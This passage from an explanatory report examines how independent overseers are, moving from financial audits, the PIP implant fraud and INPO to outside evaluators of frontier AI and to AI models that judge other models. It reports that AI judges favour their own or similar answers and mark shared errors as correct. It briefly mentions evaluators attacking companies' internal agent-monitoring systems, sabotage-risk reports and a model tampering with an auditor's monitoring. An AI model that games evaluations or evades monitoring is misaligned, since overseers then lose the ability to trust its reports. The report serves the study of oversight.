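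Forced changes of auditor are better evidence, since the company does not choose when to make them. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that the quality of companies' reported earnings there was lower in the first three years after a forced change than in later years. The European Union nevertheless adopted mandatory rotation in 2014, generally after ten years. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, considered a similar rule but dropped it after opposition in Congress.

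In DeAngelo's terms, a new auditor may find fewer problems but report a larger share of those it finds. If an established auditor finds 80% of serious misstatements and reports 70% of those, investors learn of 56%. If a more independent newcomer finds only 60% but reports 90% of those, investors learn of 54%.

These findings are a good argument against replacing overseers often, but they don't justify letting a company check itself. Overseers can gain experience without working for the company, for instance if a regulator keeps the same specialists on one type of machine for many years. The law can also require companies to share what they know, as Congress required of aircraft makers after the 737 MAX crashes.

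### The implants nobody tested

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants around the world. In about 2000, its managers began filling some of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. PIP left its purchases of industrial silicone out of its records and falsified invoices to suggest that it had bought enough medical silicone.

European law required an outside check before PIP could sell the implants. Makers of low-risk products could decide for themselves to apply the CE mark, which declares that a product meets European requirements, but makers of riskier ones needed approval from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government had judged competent. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to examine the design documents and PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the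 approved design.

TÜV assessed PIP at its factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved it each time. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV announced every visit in advance, never physically inspected an implant and never audited PIP's business records. The fraud came to light only after the French public health agency received information about possible problems in 2009. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Early studies suggested that these ruptured and leaked more often than others, and many women had them removed.

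Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the manufacturer, PIP, was using the wrong silicone. A German appeals court ruled that PIP's fraud was too sophisticated for TÜV to be expected to discover. It also held that TÜV's assessments existed to let PIP sell its products, and that TÜV was not acting in the patients' interests.

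The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body's assessments are meant to protect patients. But under the law then in force, TÜV had to make unannounced visits, examine implants or read business records only if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. The court left damages to national law.

This rule was a weak protection against fraud, because an overseer who checks only what the operator shows them is unlikely to find evidence of it. Checking the books might not have helped, since PIP had falsified them. Testing the gel would have been more reliable. PIP used industrial silicone at random, so a single implant could have contained the right gel, but if half of them contained the wrong one, an inspector who tested five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one faulty implant.

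In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's own system of controls instead of its work. This is cheaper, and an auditor can do it in many industries without being an expert in any of them. Organisations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. The audit then becomes a ritual that reassures people whether or not the work is good. When it fails, people blame the auditor and demand more audits.

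Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses must check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review published in 2026, warns that the second nurse may not have checked independently even when a double check is recorded. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, an earlier systematic review found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors, partly because most studies had not established whether the second check was independent.

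Power makes a strong argument against relying on paperwork, but Gujarat's reform showed that audits need not be rituals. Checking a quality system also has some value, because a test reveals the state of only a few implants, while a sound system covers all of them. An overseer therefore needs to both test products and check the system. PIP also chose and paid TÜV, so the case is hardly a fair test of full independence.

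The scandal heavily influenced a revision of the EU's rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Under the regulation that has applied since 2021, notified bodies must visit makers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of their devices. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that inspect them.

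### When each checker relies on the other

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* gives Sagan's reasons. Any new guard might secretly be working for the terrorists, and one such guard could defeat all the others. Guards may also make less effort if they expect a colleague to notice an intruder, which Sagan calls social shirking. Finally, people who feel well protected may take greater risks.

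Social shirking matters most for oversight, because a company's safety team may look less carefully if it knows that a regulator will look later, and the regulator may assume that the safety team has already found the obvious faults. In Sagan's example, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points, so six guards have no chance of stopping it.

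Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much this result depends on the assumption. Suppose each new guard instead reduces everyone's chance by 15% of its current value, or by 5%. If the guards succeed or fail independently and each has a chance e of stopping the attack, the chance that at least one of n guards does so is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. This gives the following results:

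| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard improves security under every set of assumptions in the table, but adding a sixth adds no security or reduces it under the first two. No public data showed which set was closest to reality. Bunn therefore called Sagan's argument a warning and not a proof, and suggested measuring the effect with mock attacks designed by people independent of the guards. He also pointed out that a larger force can protect itself against traitors, for example by never leaving one guard alone with a critical task.

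*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two laboratory experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. When the second person could not see what the first had marked, neither put in less effort. When the marks were visible, the second person searched for significantly less time than the first. In both experiments, though, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

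Adding a second overseer may help less when both share a task at the same time. Cymek describes an earlier experiment on a simulated chemical plant in which two people monitoring an automated system together checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone. Several overseers are therefore most useful if each records a judgement before seeing the others'. A regulator could run its own tests before reading the company's conclusions, though it would still need the company's technical data to design the tests.

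### The industry that inspects itself

The main counterexample to the case for separation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American power companies set up in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and fund with their dues. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on the industry's response to the accident, Rees credits this self-regulation with surprising success.

INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. Some of its members are experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what good work looks like and where problems tend to go unnoticed. They watch the operators at work and compare the plant with INPO's standards, which are stricter than the government's. INPO then briefs the company's chief executive, gives the plant a numerical grade and follows up on the weaknesses. It keeps the results confidential, but chief executives also meet as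 a group, and none of them wants to run the plant that endangers the rest.

Several conditions supported this pressure. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all the companies. They also shared some of the financial risk, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney, who considers INPO far more effective than the government's regulator, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, adds that INPO's grades affect what a plant pays for insurance.

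The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own overseer, also relied on the authority of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism helped to force out the company's top executives only after the shutdown.

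INPO is also more independent than the word "self-regulation" suggests. No plant can switch to a more lenient inspector, and the dues come from the whole industry, much as a central fund paid Gujarat's auditors. Ellis, a retired admiral who led INPO until 2012, credits its success partly to its independence from its members and to having a chief executive from outside the industry, though he has an interest in a favourable account. The visiting evaluators have a reason to be lenient, since their own plants will be inspected too, but also a reason to be strict, since an accident at the plant they are visiting would hurt their own companies.

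American reactors became much more reliable after 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the industry's own overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's failures are easier to identify. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, points out that any plant that falls below the NRC's standards must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO had always enforced its standards, Davis-Besse would not have kept running while acid ate through the lid of its reactor.

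Peer review spread abroad more easily than the conditions that supported it. The World Association of Nuclear Operators began its own peer reviews in 1991, building on INPO's experience, according to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*. TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a member, but the association's reviews at the time dealt mainly with how a plant was run, not whether its design could survive a tsunami. Japan's regulator was too weak to make up for this.

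Other industries have had trouble copying INPO. Ellis notes that nuclear companies served different regions and hardly competed, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect. Oil companies compete for the same leases and guard what they know about them. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the national commission recommended that the oil industry create a body like INPO. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute could not be relied on for safety standards while it was also the industry's main lobbyist. The industry then created its Center for Offshore Safety inside that institute.

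The American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. For many years the programme required no outside inspections and did not expel members for poor performance. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The members' shared stake in the industry's future was evidently not enough without inspections and penalties.

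AI companies would also find INPO's model hard to copy. Their fates are partly linked, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they compete for the same customers, keep their training methods secret and have no common insurance pool. No American regulator can shut down an AI model as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, so a company that ignored its peers' criticism would risk little more than embarrassment.

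### What an overseer needs besides independence

- **Skill.** An overseer has to know enough to challenge the operator's analysis, and stay long enough to learn how the operator works. This is hard to arrange where experts are scarce, as they are for advanced AI models.
- **Access.** It must be able to arrive unannounced, talk to staff and test the product itself. Eight visits to PIP achieved less than testing a handful of implants could have.
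- **Standards.** It needs a written definition of failure that predates the test, so that the operator can't negotiate the meaning of a bad result afterwards.
- **Power to act.** It must be able to stop the work, or report to someone who can. INPO had the expertise to see what was wrong at Peach Bottom, but the plant kept running until the NRC closed it.

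## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies?

Outside evaluators of advanced AI models generally know the technology well, but they need the companies' permission to examine anything the public can't, have few settled standards to test against, and cannot order a company to hold back a model. Some take no money from AI companies and so avoid the conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had at Enron, but they still need that permission.

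### Who tests the models?

The best-known private evaluator is METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research mainly tests models for deception, and SecureBio mainly tests whether they can help with biological weapons. Commercial firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break through models' safeguards. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

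Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. They found that, as of December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers in its reports but did not name them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI used outside testers less consistently. They knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

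The companies treat outside testing as an optional addition to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, describes a process in which internal teams first assess a model's dangerous abilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders can confirm the results or contribute missing expertise "in appropriate contexts", which the company chooses.

Governments have begun to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators in July. UK AISI describes it as the network's first guidance on best practice. The guidance does not cover tests of agents or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, although some of the most serious risks show up in those tests.

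### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was about to release. An evaluation like this can begin only if the company agrees to it and its terms.

OpenAI let METR use the final version of the model and a "railfree" version with guardrails removed. Testing without guardrails matters because they can hide what a model can do, and someone might later get around them. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding software for outside assessors and updated its answers to a questionnaire about its main safety claims. This was more access than evaluators usually get, since they rarely see a model's full reasoning. But METR used the model through an API, a connection to OpenAI's computers, so it could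 not examine the model's internal workings.

Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model before release, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some of that time has been wasted because companies updated models in the middle of a test, limited how many questions evaluators could ask, or switched to a weaker version without warning when their computers were busy.

METR's main test estimates a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The results can be very uncertain. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to nearly six hours. METR also warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its own choices about how to analyze the results.

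OpenAI did not pay METR, which is funded by donations and does not accept money from AI companies. However, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its summary before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In IEEE's terms, METR was financially but not managerially independent of OpenAI, because it needed OpenAI's approval to report its findings. OpenAI has a good reason to let its lawyers remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. It is harder to see why its communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's image, should have to approve a safety finding.

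If METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol too dangerous to release, it could have told OpenAI and asked to publish the finding. But it could not have delayed the release, and its agreement with OpenAI gave the company a way to keep the finding from the public.

Some unfavorable findings lead to repairs, and some become public. The British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They published a report in October 2026 saying they had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had published similar findings about Anthropic's monitoring in March.

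These reports are good evidence that evaluators can publish criticism and still get access. But a company can fix a vulnerability before the report comes out, so publication is less damaging than a finding that its next model is unsafe to release. Outsiders also can't tell how many findings companies have refused to let evaluators publish.

Anthropic has tried another way of protecting its secrets. In February 2026 it gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that the model would secretly work against the people using it. METR (2026) reviewed that copy and a revised version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews in full, explained how it had done them, and promised an update if later changes to the public version affected its opinions. An outsider who has read the whole report can tell the public whether the missing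 passages matter, as METR did for one of Anthropic's earlier sabotage reports.

### How much can an outsider conclude?

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. They write that auditing in this full sense does not yet exist.

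They want auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company that made it. An auditor might examine the best-behaved model while the company runs a riskier one elsewhere. The company might change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination, and protecting the public product well does little good if thieves can steal the model from a poorly protected research server.

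The events at OpenAI in June 2026 illustrate the first of these errors. METR published its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day before the security alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Because the model that did most of the damage was not yet up for release, METR's evaluation could have been entirely correct without revealing anything about this danger to the public.

To make such limits visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

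| Level | Time and access | What an outsider can conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system; some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problems in this system | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months at least; a partial view of how models work; logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
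| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and relevant decisions | The company is not hiding any major training run or safety problem | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several separately chosen teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company is keeping an agreed limit even if it is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

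Auditing at the higher levels is more like verifying arms control treaties than like an ordinary audit. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies.

A paper published in January 2026 rated current practice at AAL-1 at best, a level at which auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. It counted METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, from 2025, among the earliest audits to reach that level. Most evaluations fell short of it because evaluators usually had no more access than an ordinary customer. Staff of METR and Apollo are among the paper's many co-authors, and their organisations would benefit from a larger market for audits. But the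 rating is unflattering to their own work, which makes it more credible.

Some work since then has gone further and has some of the wider scope of AAL-2. METR attacked the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI to test how the companies control models they use internally, and it also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. But the attacks took only three weeks each, with one or two people, whereas an AAL-2 audit would take months and include interviews with staff across the company.

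### Rules on conflicts of interest

A deeper audit is more convincing only if the auditor is free to report what it finds, so Brundage and colleagues require more independence at each level. At AAL-1, auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they must also earn their income from several sources, publish the terms of the engagement, and observe cooling-off periods when they move between an AI company and an audit firm. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

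An evaluator's pay should never depend on the result, and audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for an evaluator who accepts a narrower test or gives it more control over the report. Companies and evaluators now negotiate each contract privately, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its own contracts.

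Evaluators have started to write common rules. In December 2025, METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the company. They also cite it to support their rule that payment must not depend on the findings, and to support evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods.

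AEF-1 is a useful start, because readers can't allow for ties that nobody has disclosed. But disclosure alone was a poor remedy in financial auditing. The forum's members are also writing rules for themselves, and no body like the PCAOB can inspect their work or bar them from the field. Apollo Research, which is not one of the forum's founders, has published its own rules. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) uses larger and older industries as the model for AI evaluation.

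### Money, jobs and access

AI evaluators get their money from philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR has gone furthest to avoid company money. It refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, and in August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for the whole field. A well-known evaluator like METR can raise a lot of money from donors, but smaller ones may have to choose between accepting company fees and closing.

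An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still be biased. METR's stated mission rests on the belief that humanity could lose control of AI, and many of its donors probably share that belief. METR and these donors may be more ready to believe a worrying result than a reassuring one, much as S&P may have rated bonds too strictly when investors paid for its ratings. Such a bias is less dangerous in a safety check than the opposite one, but it gives a company a fair reason to want a chance to correct errors before publication.

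METR also uses a large amount of free computing from the companies, provided as tokens, the units of text by which they charge for their models. A company that stopped providing free tokens could make METR's next evaluation of its models much smaller, although the tokens don't fund salaries. Even if METR paid for every token, it would still need the companies to give it access to unreleased models.

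Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now examine. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, signed an agreement on leaving OpenAI that included a promise not to disparage the company. Barnes later wrote that it was unlikely to be enforceable, and sold all of their OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest. Former OpenAI employees also founded AVERI, which aims to develop standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Miles Brundage, lead author of the paper on frontier AI auditing, is one of them.

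Selling shares removes a direct financial interest, but not friendships or the possibility of a well-paid job at an AI company later. In the small experiments by Moore and colleagues, taking a side biased people but getting to know the client did not, which offers some reassurance about friendships. If that holds more widely, an evaluator who works for the public and has friends at OpenAI may judge it more fairly than a stranger whom OpenAI has hired.

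Evaluators depend on companies most for access to the next model. Without it, they can't do much of their most useful work, however much money they have. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid or soften findings that might anger a company. They give no example of an evaluator doing so, and the published attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring are evidence that evaluators don't always give in to the pressure. But both of DeAngelo's conditions, discovering problems and reporting them, are at risk when a company controls evaluators' access and must approve their reports.

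Evaluators' access was once even less secure. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an older statement in which METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. Evaluators now work under contracts, but these usually cover one evaluation at a time.

### No settled standards

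Aviation and finance are imperfect guides to AI because no standard for a safe AI model is as detailed and widely accepted as theirs. An aircraft engineer can compare a wing with a written rule about the load it must bear, and an accountant can compare a company's books with accounting standards.

The word "audit" has no settled meaning in AI. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed writing about audits of system integration, which examine how an AI system's parts work together and with the people and other systems around them. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that met their criteria. Nearly 75% used internal auditing, more than half did not specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Together, the documents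 used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities.

Some audits also measured the wrong thing. Davis and colleagues cite one that claimed to examine systems for diagnosing skin cancer but reported only how accurately the underlying models classified images. In aerospace, by contrast, they found that outside auditors follow a recognised standard and test for faults at the level where the faults arise.

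The review is weak evidence about the evaluators of frontier models because its searches ended in November 2024, it excluded audits of a model alone, and fewer than 30% of its documents concerned general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. It does show that researchers often call work an audit even when no independent party has checked anything against a standard.

Without a standard, an AI audit is less informative, and a company could reasonably argue that the outside auditor's verdict is just another opinion. Making the auditor independent doesn't solve this problem. But independence matters more when there is no standard, because unclear rules leave more room for bias, as they did for the auditors whom Moore and colleagues studied.

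Unlike with aircraft, a second team can repeat many tests of an AI model's abilities at modest cost, as engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they re-measured the pollution from the same chimneys. Reproducing an AI test is still difficult, because evaluators often don't publish their exact questions, and small changes to the model or its settings can alter the result. But if a company keeps the tested version available, a second evaluator can catch carelessness or leniency in the first evaluation.

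### Few experts outside the companies

Of the differences between AI and other regulated fields, the shortage of experts most weakens the case for strict separation. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. A rule that excluded them all would leave evaluators independent but less able to find problems. Evidence from finance suggests that this loss would matter, since audits may be less reliable in the first years after a company changes auditors.

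Brundage and colleagues therefore accept some compromises. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company, but other team members could hold shares if they disclose them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could do narrow technical work on an audit that someone else leads.

The shortage of experts is a good reason to relax rules about who may work as an evaluator, but not to let companies choose their evaluators or approve the evaluators' reports, since neither would add experts. The shortage may also ease as demand grows. Brundage and colleagues point out that demand for product testing eventually produced large independent laboratories, though often only after governments made testing compulsory.

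### Secrets worth stealing

Every outsider with deep access to an AI company gives thieves another target. A frontier model is a computer file that can be worth billions of dollars, and a thief who copied it could run it without the company's safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Attackers already target evaluators. METR reported that attackers stole one of its keys to publicly available models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps information from most METR staff.

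The risk of theft should shape how evaluators get access, but it is a poor reason to keep them out. Financial auditors, prospective buyers of companies and security testers all see valuable secrets under strict controls. AI evaluators could work on the company's premises and take nothing away. The nonprofit OpenMined has also worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try out software that lets evaluators run tests without either side revealing its secrets, though so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

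Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company trains its model on the questions, the model can score well because it has seen the answers, and the questions become useless. Companies often refuse to guarantee that they won't do this, though protecting the questions would be a small burden on them.

### Models that change within weeks

An airliner's design changes little for years, so a careful approval stays useful, but an AI company may change a model, its instructions or its filters within days of an evaluation. Insiders have an advantage here because they can test each change as they make it, while outsiders may learn of it only after release.

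This weakens the case for relying on occasional outside inspections, but not the case for independence, because an evaluator could stay with a company throughout the year and still be independent. Brundage and colleagues suggest timing each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. They would state which version and safeguards each conclusion covers, and the conclusion would lapse if either changed significantly.

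People could not re-examine a model every time its behaviour shifts, so Brundage and colleagues would have software monitor it continuously and alert auditors to the fastest changes. This requires lasting access to the company's systems, which evaluators do not have if they need a new invitation for each model.

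## Can AI systems be relied on to check other AI systems?

People cannot read everything that AI models now produce, so companies increasingly use one model to check another. Language models grade answers during training, review code, run safety tests and judge research, often for the company that built both the checker and the model being checked. AI agents have also begun to do safety research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a programme run by Anthropic, reported that agents had devised training methods that made other models less prone to failures such as deception and flattery.

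A model has no salary or career to protect, so a company cannot bribe it to stay silent, as it might bribe a human inspector. But the company chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what to do with its findings. The model may also rate text like its own more highly and make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

### Do models favour their own answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported an early test of self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own output too highly. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by a person or another model, without being told who had written which. GPT-4 changed its answer 25% of the time when the order of the summaries was reversed, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time, so the researchers asked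 every question in both orders and averaged the results.

When two models each compare their own summaries with the other's, their average confidence that their own are better should add up to 100% if both judge on quality alone. The total was higher for every pair of models, so the two could not both be right. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models that recognised it better also favoured it more.

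In another test, the researchers put false labels on the summaries. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary wrongly labelled as their own. The labels had no clear effect with the other set or with Llama 2.

Later work has greatly reduced the estimated size of this bias. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to judge answers to it, and will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. To account for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The question was just as hard, but the judge had no answer of its own to favour. When they repeated four earlier studies this way, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no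 longer statistically significant.

Some bias remained after the correction, and it was large for a few models. On a test of general helpfulness, when Google's Gemma 2 9B had written the worse answer, it gave that answer an average 43.5% chance of being the better one, and nearly 23 percentage points of that remained after the correction. On this test, the three smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family had essentially no bias left, while the largest one tested still had about 12 points.

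More capable models are not necessarily fairer judges of their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of their self-preference is justified, because their answers are better. But when their answers were wrong, strong models were more biased towards them than weak models were towards their own wrong answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which greater ability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

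Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 well-known claims about language models on 20 newer models. They found that 22 effects had largely disappeared, but three, including self-preference, had grown stronger. They reran the original set-ups, so some of the increase in self-preference may come from the uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues removed.

The 2025 paper found that having an AI judge reason step by step before it decides reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this effect.

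The bias seems to be weaker when the task has a definite right answer. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether four models resisted valid corrections to their own writing. A fixed program decided whether each text followed its instructions, and the researchers detected no self-preference in 85 comparisons. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five leading models forecast how proposed changes would affect the results of small experiments. No model was significantly more optimistic about its own ideas than the other four were about the same ideas.

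### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the judge stops it from favouring its own answers, but it may still favour models that resemble it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine judges, 39 other models and 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in its own words. The judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure separately how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes resembled the judge's.

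Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they erred independently, they would both be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 81.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (90 − 81.3)/(100 − 81.3), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

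All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

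Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is worrying for oversight, because people are most likely to depend on AI judges when models are too capable for people to check. But the study could not show that similarity causes the favourable marks, and it used models from 2024 and earlier.

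*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in larger samples. The study tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another set of 12,032. When two models in the first set both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In the second set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than less accurate ones, even when different companies had made them.

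A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each of several companies as a judge and found that these judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company. They underrated stronger models because they marked an answer wrong whenever their own answer was wrong and the stronger model's was right. A weak judge could therefore approve the errors it shares with a model and penalise the model's improvements.

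How much a second checker adds depends on r, the correlation between the two checkers' misses. If their miss rates are a and b, the probability that both miss a problem is ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b)). Kim and colleagues report that one pair of models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong on about 22% of the test questions. The two gave the same answer on 99.87% of those questions and agreed even more often over the whole test, so each model's own error rate must also have been about 22%.

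With a = b = 0.22, if the errors were independent, both models would have been wrong on ab, or about 4.8%, of the questions. The square root is 0.172, so r is (0.22 − 0.048)/0.172, or almost exactly 1. A company that used one of these models to check the other's answers would catch practically none of the errors. Two different firms sell the models, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

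This pair is an extreme case. The 60% average covers only questions that both models got wrong and leaves out how often that happened, so it is not a value of r. Most second checkers would catch more than the second checker in this pair, but a buyer could not have known from the company names how little it would add.

### How different does the checker have to be?

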